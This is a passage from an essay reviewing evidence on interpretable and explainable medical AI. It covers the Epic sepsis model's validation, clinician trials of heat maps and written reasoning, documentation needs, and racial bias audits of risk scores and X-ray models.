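Google researchers developed a similar audit, in which a team of experts from different fields reviews generated images. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes the results as hypotheses about which visual signals are associated with a diagnosis. Treating them as hypotheses is sensible, because in both studies led by DeGrave the strongest evidence came when the researchers changed one feature and saw the output change.

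Finding a fault also gives developers the chance to repair it. Roxana Daneshjou, a member of the dermatology team, made this point to Stanford HAI about a classifier that had wrongly linked hairiness to the likelihood of melanoma. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* describes one method of repair. A teacher compares original and altered images and judges whether the alteration removed the real evidence for the diagnosis. The method then generates examples of combinations that were scarce in the training data. For a COVID-19 model, these might be positive X-rays without the telltale letter.

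Searching for hidden faults in this way requires access to the models. The dermatology team needed each classifier's weights, but the developers of several other prominent models declined to provide them. The team also could not obtain a later version of one academic model, although that version had been approved for use in Europe. The two apps were already available to consumers, but their makers had not published their training methods.

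### The Epic sepsis model

Secrecy was also the main source of opacity in a widely used warning system for sepsis. Epic Systems, whose medical record software has about 41% of the American inpatient market, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as a penalised logistic regression, which is an ordinary logistic regression fitted with a penalty on large weights. A statistician with the weights could have understood how it worked, but the model was proprietary.

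In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they used, it flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Other hospitals also tested the model, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results.

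| Model and test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own tests at three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| Version 1, University of Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| Version 1, 11 sites pooled by Patel and colleagues | 0.65 (sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72) |
| Version 1, four health systems, tested by Wong and colleagues | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, the same four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

External validation exposed this weakness without anyone having to inspect the model's internals. Epic disputed the Michigan study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little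 clinical meaning. Nobody could find that problem by reading the model's weights, because it concerns the choice of outcome the model was built to predict.

Another possible cause, according to Wong and colleagues, is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. If the score rises only after the order, it can look accurate in a test without giving the doctor new information. A list of the model's inputs would have been enough to raise this concern.

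System documentation could therefore have helped a good deal. If Epic had published its definition of sepsis, the model's inputs and the details of its three test sites, any hospital or outside researcher would have had reasons to test the model before trusting its alerts. Epic writes briefs on its models for customers, but Patel and colleagues note that reading them requires institutional access. Even with complete documentation, a hospital could not have known how well the model would perform on its own wards, because performance varied so much from site to site.

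Makers also have to document how they measured performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC for version 2 of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. By the second measure, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but the second would matter more to a nurse who has to answer the alerts.

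Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, adds up many decision trees and is harder to interpret than the original. Hospitals can tune it to their own records, as all four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did. It outperformed version 1 at all four, across 227,091 patient encounters. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The cut-off score for catching 60% was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get very different results.

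Exposing a fault protects patients only if hospitals act on it. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, and 95 were using version 2.

### London's reading of the asthma rule

The philosopher Alex John London departs from the usual reading of the asthma rule by arguing that whether the model was wrong depends on its purpose. If the aim was to predict who would die under standard care, the model was right, because standard care for asthmatics included intensive treatment. A hospital could use such a model to find patients who remain in danger despite standard care and might benefit from more.

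On this view, the mistake was basing admission decisions on a prediction that assumes such care. London adds that the problem extends beyond asthma, because every patient's outcome reflects care that the data left out, and patients with different histories receive different care. He argues that if the records had included the treatments, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is very dangerous for pneumonia patients who do not get intensive care.

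He proposes working out which judgements a dataset can support, testing the model's accuracy at those tasks on real-world data, and allowing its use only for them. He also warns that a readable model can make matters worse, because people who see a plausible association may assume it is causal and start using the model for decisions it has not been tested for.

London is right about the source of the error, and his point suggests that deleting the asthma term did not fix the model, because the edited version is still based on treated patients. The terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease probably had the same flaw, and other terms may have smaller distortions that no doctor would notice.

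The usual reply is that people have to suspect a fault before they can test for it. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable by Design*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) warn that a black box may rely on spurious correlations that stay undetected until they cause errors in practice. The asthma rule is an example, since it would have raised the model's score on a standard test.

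London's answer works for the pneumonia model, because knowing that the data came from hospital inpatients was enough reason to demand a proper test before using the model to send people home. But the testers must still decide which groups of patients to count separately. Checking each of the 46 characteristics in the pneumonia data is manageable, but checking all 1,035 pairs of them at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 52 false alarms by chance, even if the model harmed no one. Images have no such list of characteristics to check, because hospital databases don't record details like the style of the letter "R" or the pinkness of a photograph.

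The reply is right that testers need some reason to suspect a fault, but that reason need not come from an interpretable model. A table of the neural network's average predicted risk for patients with each characteristic could have revealed the low figure for asthmatics, if a doctor had read it. Researchers found faults in the opaque COVID-19 and melanoma classifiers by altering images and observing the response. An interpretable model still makes the search easier, because an examiner can read every term instead of guessing which inputs to vary.

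## Trust and how clinicians use explanations

A clinician usually has minutes to decide about one patient, while a developer can spend weeks searching a model for faults. The clinician also sees only the model's recommendation and perhaps an explanation of it. More trust in the AI helps patients only if the AI is reliable, yet the usual argument for showing explanations is that clinicians will not trust the AI without them.

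### Trust and appropriate reliance

Researchers often measure trust as a feeling, by asking clinicians how much they trust a system or how confident they are in a decision. Appropriate reliance is a behaviour, in which the clinician follows the AI when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a computer by putting more faith in it than in one's own judgement.

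A fall in trust can be a sensible reaction to a poor model. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for fractures on X-rays of the arm and hand, at first alone and then with a heat map and the AI's diagnosis. The AI had done well on its original test images, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. Because 12 of the 21 showed no abnormality, a program that called every examination normal would have scored the same. The participants reported less trust in the AI at the end than at the beginning. Its feedback generally made them more accurate, but it did not help when the AI was wrong.

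Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose an explanation makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. In 100 yes-or-no cases where the AI is right 80 times, the doctors gain eight correct answers and lose two. Their accuracy rises by six points, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is always right, any explanation that persuades people will look helpful. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct, so it cannot show whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice.

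A good trial therefore includes some wrong advice and counts those cases separately, but few researchers have done this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies measuring it | Studies reporting a positive effect |
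|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Resistance to wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 |

Most of these studies were small, with ten or fewer clinicians in 33 of the 51, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Even so, the table shows that clinicians generally like explanations and say they understand them, but there is little evidence that explanations protect them from the AI's mistakes.

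### The argument from critical engagement

Explanations might improve reliance by giving clinicians reasons they can question. Lim et al. call this critical engagement and compare it to a discussion with a colleague. In one of their examples, a doctor plans one treatment but a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a genetic disease the doctor had overlooked. In another case, the doctor might find that the model's association with ethnicity is false and reject its advice.

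A doctor who disagrees with an opaque model cannot do this. If the model is more accurate than most doctors, keeping to the original plan is probably worse for the patient. If the doctor defers to the model, they abandon their own judgement without knowing what is wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a possible loss of integrity. The doctor may also make up a reason for the model's advice, and so mislead both themselves and the patient.

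Lim and colleagues also expect clinicians to learn from a model's reasons. They describe research on cardiac arrest in which an AI model linked patients' outcomes to creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates kidney function. Researchers then developed a new score that included creatinine to help decide which patients should receive a form of life support. An experienced nurse might suspect cardiac arrest without being able to say why. If a model's explanation identified the patient's breathing pattern, the nurse could state the reason and look for the same pattern in future patients.

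Finally, clinicians who always defer to a model may lose the ability to notice its mistakes, and then depend on it even more. Lim and colleagues think that engaging with the model's reasons would keep clinicians using this ability. They cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance on automated systems, though the effect depended on the type of explanation and the field. Explanations might also prevent under-reliance, since in other experiments people quickly came to distrust an automated aid after it made errors they could not explain. Lim and colleagues accept that critical engagement takes time, which emergency staff may not have.

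One objection is that a model's real reasons may not be useful to anyone. The philosopher Anantharaman Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a model that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy largely because the patient, Hal, likes to play badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may be a proxy for an active life, so the doctor could use it to start a discussion about what Hal values. This reply is weak because the doctor could ask Hal about his life without the model, and would still not know whether the recommendation was sound.

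A different objection is that clinicians do not need the model's own reasons. A second program, such as a language model, could write a plausible justification for each recommendation, and the clinician could engage with that instead. Lim and colleagues grant that this might sometimes work, but they think the model's actual reasons are usually better, for several reasons:

- People often mistake a persuasive argument for a sound one, especially under stress or when they already agree with the conclusion. A program that can justify anything is like a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor has hired to defend every decision.
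- Even a program that refused to defend bad decisions would be offering reasons that nobody had tested on new patients. The reasons of an accurate transparent model are the ones that produced its accurate predictions.
- If the second program's reasoning also predicted well, the hospital could use that program as its main model.

The first of these points also counts against critical engagement, because clinicians who cannot reliably spot a bad argument may also miss a bad reason in a transparent model. The second point is also limited, because an accurate model can rely on some bad reasons, as with the asthma rule. Whether critical engagement protects patients therefore depends on how clinicians react when they see the reasons behind wrong advice.

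### Heat maps and biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with it, including three with predictions from a biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

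| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but this could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were with no AI. With the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher in the group that saw heat maps, but the two intervals overlap heavily.

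Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, with heat maps that highlighted signs of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the maps obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice and ignore the predictions. Most of the loss in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

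Lim and colleagues take this trial as a reason to design better explanations and to teach clinicians how to read them. Both may help, but Jabbour and colleagues did not compare trained clinicians with untrained ones, so their results cannot show that training does. The trial was also an online survey with fairly young participants, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients.

Other studies of heat maps have had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions after seeing it were for the worse. The reviewers still count this among the 23 studies with a positive effect on decisions,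 because accuracy was higher with the prediction and heat map together than without AI. Nearly all of that rise came from the prediction, so the figure of 23 overstates what explanations add.

The review also covers several studies that looked at wrong advice or at how clinicians used the explanations:

- In a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, even when the researchers added numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand.
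- Ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time even in cases that it had misclassified, whatever kind of explanation they saw.
- Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations led to lower accuracy than the simplest display.
- An eye-tracking study found that doctors did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe.

Very few researchers have tested explanations in routine care. In one emergency department, an AI's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19, shown with heat maps, did not change the diagnoses of 45 doctors treating patients. In another study, doctors at three centres graded narrowing of the carotid artery more accurately with an explainable system. Ud Din and colleagues report no comparison with the same system without explanations, so the improvement may have come from the AI's predictions.

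### Explaining a drug dose

A heat map may fail because a coloured patch is hard to interpret. A list of the patient characteristics that influenced the model should be easier to question, since doctors already think in those terms. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested such lists with 86 intensive-care doctors in the UK. The doctors prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. In some cases they had no help. In others they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most influential characteristics.

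The AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without help. When doctors also saw the list of characteristics, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation did not make the advice more influential. The vasopressor results showed the same pattern. Doctors spent about as long on a case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), which suggests they did not study it closely.

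Senior doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 1.97 out of 5, and doctors in training rated it at 2.22. These ratings did not predict who followed the AI's advice, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that measure the value of an explanation by asking clinicians what they think of it.

The experiment could not show whether the AI improved the prescriptions, because experts do not agree on the right doses for sepsis. A smaller shift might have been a good result if doctors were rejecting bad recommendations. Some participants complained that the listed characteristics made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma, because AI may be most valuable when it finds patterns that doctors cannot see, but explanations based on such patterns are unlikely to convince doctors.

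One solution is to make explanations agree with medical knowledge. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* for a neural network that recommends insulin doses. Doctors reviewed the explanations, and engineers adjusted the explanation method until its output was medically reasonable. Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, and the researchers compared these with a specialist panel's recommendations.

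| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the panel's dose (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Clinicians' confidence (out of 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation than with no AI, but the change from adding the explanation, from 1.01 to 0.89, was not significant. That change may also partly reflect practice, since the clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart. Only the four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate. The senior clinicians barely improved, but their confidence rose too.

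The researchers also tested faulty explanations on ten cases. They kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation so that it matched each characteristic with the wrong effect. The benefit of the AI shrank or turned into a loss, and junior clinicians were the most vulnerable. This shows that clinicians take in the content of explanations, and that a bad explanation can undermine good advice. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the decline may have come from clinicians feeling less sure, which is reasonable when an explanation makes no sense.

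The adjusted explanations can also hide faults in the network. Before the adjustment, the explanation for one patient suggested that a rise in blood sugar after an insulin cut had lowered the recommended dose. The doctors judged this to be wrong, and in the adjusted explanation the same factor raised the dose. The engineers had changed the explanation method but not the network. If the network really had used this information the wrong way round, clinicians would no longer see a fault they ought to know about. Making explanations more plausible in this way risks turning them into the after-the-fact justifications that Lim and colleagues warn against.

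### Written reasoning

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to dispute than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in 2023, and newer models had long overtaken it.

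| | Bare answer | Five ranked diagnoses | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (80% if any of the five counts) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| How often radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
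| How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist chose the first diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the written reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the answer. This is the largest benefit of an explanation in any of the trials described here, but part of it came from GPT-4's answers being more accurate. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, and 15 when it didn't. A radiologist who copied every answer would have gained five points without reading any of the reasoning.

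Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They first looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in these cases was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the bare answer. The reasoning had no significant effect, but leaving out the other cases made a real benefit harder to detect. They then analysed all the cases, adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In this analysis, the reasoning significantly raised the odds of a correct diagnosis, by about two-thirds. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the advantage over the bare answer was not significant at the 5% level. The reasoning probably helped somewhat, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only 23 or 24 radiologists.

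The authors suggest that the reasoning helped because radiologists could better judge whether GPT-4 was right. The figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, where radiologists often accepted the first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with the bare answer. They followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when shown the reasoning and 25–31% when shown the bare answer. Any improvement in reliance over the bare answer came from radiologists following correct diagnoses more often.

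The radiologists also showed little sign of checking the argument. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with faulty reasoning, they accepted it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis for themselves, but if their decisions had depended on evaluating the reasoning, we would expect higher acceptance when it was sound. Written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the trial cannot show that radiologists benefited from seeing the model's actual reasons.

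The ranked list is a warning because it resembles good medical practice, in which doctors consider several diagnoses so that they do not settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. They also report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so radiologists also lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice. With a much more accurate model, under-reliance could become the larger problem, and a different format might work best.

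### Designs that make clinicians compare

Some researchers have tried displays that make the clinician do more of the reasoning. One shows similar cases for the clinician to compare with the patient. In a study of 16 clinicians described by Ud Din and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Most of the benefit went to specialists, and there was no sign of complacency. Another display presents the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ten clinicians were more accurate with it than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the AI's reliability. Of the six direct tests of safety in the review, only these two had positive results.

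The reviewers' conclusion that explanations based on examples are more promising than heat maps is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They give most weight to an experiment in which 118 people preferred altered images, which showed what would change the AI's answer, over two kinds of heat map. The participants were not medical experts, and the experiment measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction, not whether they could catch the AI's mistakes. In another study, six clinicians saw explanations that compared parts of a scan with typical examples and rated its medical features. They became more confident in the AI's predictions whether or not these were correct.

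Explanations that use medical concepts have also had some success. Ud Din and colleagues report that seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with an interactive system that gave such explanations. In a different study of prostate scans, ten radiologists found heat maps untrustworthy and hard to understand. At six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three-quarters of fetal ultrasound cases. However, the insulin and sepsis experiments showed that confidence and ratings of usefulness poorly predict what clinicians do.

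The evidence therefore gives hospitals no good reason to rely on a heat map or a list of influential characteristics to catch wrong predictions. Either may be useful for other purposes, such as directing a radiologist to part of a scan. Written reasoning has the best result for overall accuracy, but not for catching errors. Similar cases and opposing arguments are the most promising designs for catching errors, but they need trials with far more than 16 clinicians.

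These findings weaken the argument from critical engagement but do not refute it. Most of the explanations in the trials were post hoc, and Lim and colleagues make their claim only for interpretable models and high-fidelity explanations. The argument also holds that explanations teach clinicians when to rely on the AI and prevent them from losing skills, but Ud Din and colleagues found no study of medical imaging that followed clinicians over time to test either claim.

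### What clinicians say they need

When researchers ask clinicians what they want to know about an AI system, many of the answers concern system documentation. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians most wanted to know which patients' data the developer had used to train the model, so that they could judge whether it applied to their own patient. They wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developer had left out. One clinician said a doctor might forget that groups such as pregnant women and people with a high body mass index were missing.

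The paper gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed treatment. Some people used it to choose a patient's first treatment, which it wasn't designed for, and this led to inadequate recommendations. A clear statement of the tool's intended use could have revealed the mistake, but an explanation of how it had calculated a patient's risk might not have.

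The clinicians also wanted performance figures they could act on. Several found AUC hard to interpret, and one pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still be a poor choice if its balance of sensitivity and specificity does not suit the clinical question. The clinicians preferred figures for false positives and false negatives, and wanted to know when a prediction was good enough to base a treatment decision on. The AI experts added that a model should show the uncertainty of its predictions, so that clinicians can recognise an unusual patient.

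AI experts and clinicians disagreed about how to prevent misuse. Some AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the intended group, or at least to display a warning. Clinicians worried that they would stop reading the warnings, and some thought the decision should be theirs. One said that a 72-year-old patient may be fitter than their age suggests, so a strict age limit could exclude someone the model would help. Both groups wanted a short summary inside the software, with further detail for those who had time to read it.

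Mingels (2026) reanalysed the same interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* and concluded that clinicians wanted guidance they could act on more than technical transparency. They largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but said they had limited support when a system was uncertain or made an error.

Sixteen interviews are too few to represent a profession, and all eight clinicians worked in specialised hospitals or institutes. The interviewers also showed them three sample formats for documentation, which probably steered the conversation toward documentation. The interviews do not show that clinicians would make better decisions if they got what they asked for.

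Still, their requests address a weakness of explanations. A clinician deciding whether to follow a prediction needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and an explanation can be clear and persuasive without showing this. When Chapagai and colleagues tried to filter out false alarms on chest X-rays, the model's confidence was more useful than its heat maps. A hospital could also show how often the model had been right for similar patients. This differs from showing the similar cases themselves, and none of the trials described here measured how it affects clinicians' decisions.

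## Fairness between groups of patients

A model that performs well overall can still do worse for some groups of patients than for others. People who call a model unfair may be objecting to its results or to the procedure. Results are fair when error rates are similar across groups. A procedure is fair when patients can examine the reasons for a decision and contest them. A hospital can achieve one without the other. It could keep its reasons secret and still make equally few mistakes for every group, or publish a simple rule that puts poorer patients at a disadvantage.

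Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu think testing can settle worries about fairness. This is plausible for worries about an AI's results, but the tester still has to choose what to measure.

### Measuring error rates by group

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor needs each patient's score, group and correct diagnosis, as well as the cut-off, but not the model's formula. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals that record race. Each model detects one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. The table shows the median rates for patients under 40 at one of the hospitals.

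| | Hispanic or Latino patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with the finding that the model flagged | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| X-rays with the finding that the model missed | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| X-rays without the finding that the model flagged | 13 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

White patients get more false alarms and Hispanic patients get more missed findings, so neither group clearly does better. This pattern arises when a model gives one group lower scores overall and the hospital uses the same cut-off for everyone.

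Among patients of all ages at this hospital, the gap in false alarms between racial groups was statistically significant in 107 of the 117 models, with a median of 12 per 100 X-rays. At the other hospital it was significant in 54 models, with a median of 6. No model had a significant racial gap in AUC at either hospital, although at the first hospital the test would usually have missed a gap smaller than about 0.08. Based on these results, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest looking at the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test this remedy. Using image networks trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group did not shrink the gaps.

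When the researchers pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUC. The hospitals treat different mixes of patients, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races. An auditor has to know where the test patients came from, so the system's documentation should include this information.

Equal error rates are only one definition of fair results. Suppose a model flags 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it in each of two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 200 people have the disease, so the model flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, and two-thirds of its alarms are correct. In the second group, only 50 people have the disease, so the model flags 40 of them and 95 healthy people, and 30% of its alarms are correct. A model that raises any false alarms can have both equal error rates and equally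 reliable alarms only if the disease is equally common in both groups. Otherwise, someone has to decide which of the two matters more, and reading the model's formula would not settle that.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They choose patients using commercial software that gives each one a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45%.

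The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients for sicker Black patients until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill, which raised Black patients' share to 46.5%.

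The cause was the software's target, which was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors all reduce the care that Black patients receive. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not help because the disparity was in the costs.

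An audit of the software's cost predictions would have found no bias, because they were about equally good for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers found the bias because they had the software's inputs, scores and target, and could link them to diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results. Outsiders rarely get this access because most such software is proprietary. A readable formula would have been much less useful. It would probably have raised the score for diabetes, earlier hospital stays and high past spending, and it would have had no race term to delete. A doctor could see that the asthma rule was wrong, but each of these terms could look reasonable even though the total measured the wrong thing.

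Knowing the target would have helped more. Researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs, so a statement that the score predicts cost would have given an informed reader a reason to compare scores with illness. To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in what they predicted.

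| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model that predicts illness selects almost twice as many Black patients as the one that predicts total cost. It captures less future spending but more future illness, which is closer to the programme's purpose. The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together with the researchers, it tried a new target combining health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

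Doctors had corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

### Race in medical images

Keeping race out of a model is even harder with images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally think is impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The chest X-ray networks also worked well on images from hospitals that were not in their training data.

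The researchers could not find an explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the X-rays, to remove differences in bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95. The networks could recognise race in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

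Heat maps did not explain how the models predicted race, because no region of the images consistently drove the predictions. When the researchers covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, one-ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

Results have differed for other kinds of image. On heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race prediction was less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. It suggests that the models were detecting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. On heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) had more success with Grad-CAM, which pointed to fat under the skin and to image artefacts outside the heart. When the researchers altered the images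 to check this, networks still predicted race accurately with the heart removed, but did worse when the image showed little except the heart.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used a system of language and image models to compare chest X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled as White or Asian. The system reported more implanted drug ports in the X-rays labelled White and more normal lungs in those labelled Asian. They conclude that such models recognise race largely through non-biological factors, such as differences in hospital practice. Their evidence is too weak for this conclusion, because they did not alter the images to test whether the classifier used these differences. The reported differences may also be wrong, since the system's top-ranked description scored only 47% on a benchmark with known answers.

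A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) makes this point, citing research in which diagnostic X-ray models encoded race about as strongly as a general-purpose image network. The false-alarm gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues measured were also about as large with a random-weight image network that had learned nothing about race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, treats the presence of demographic information as a guide to where researchers should test whether a model uses it.

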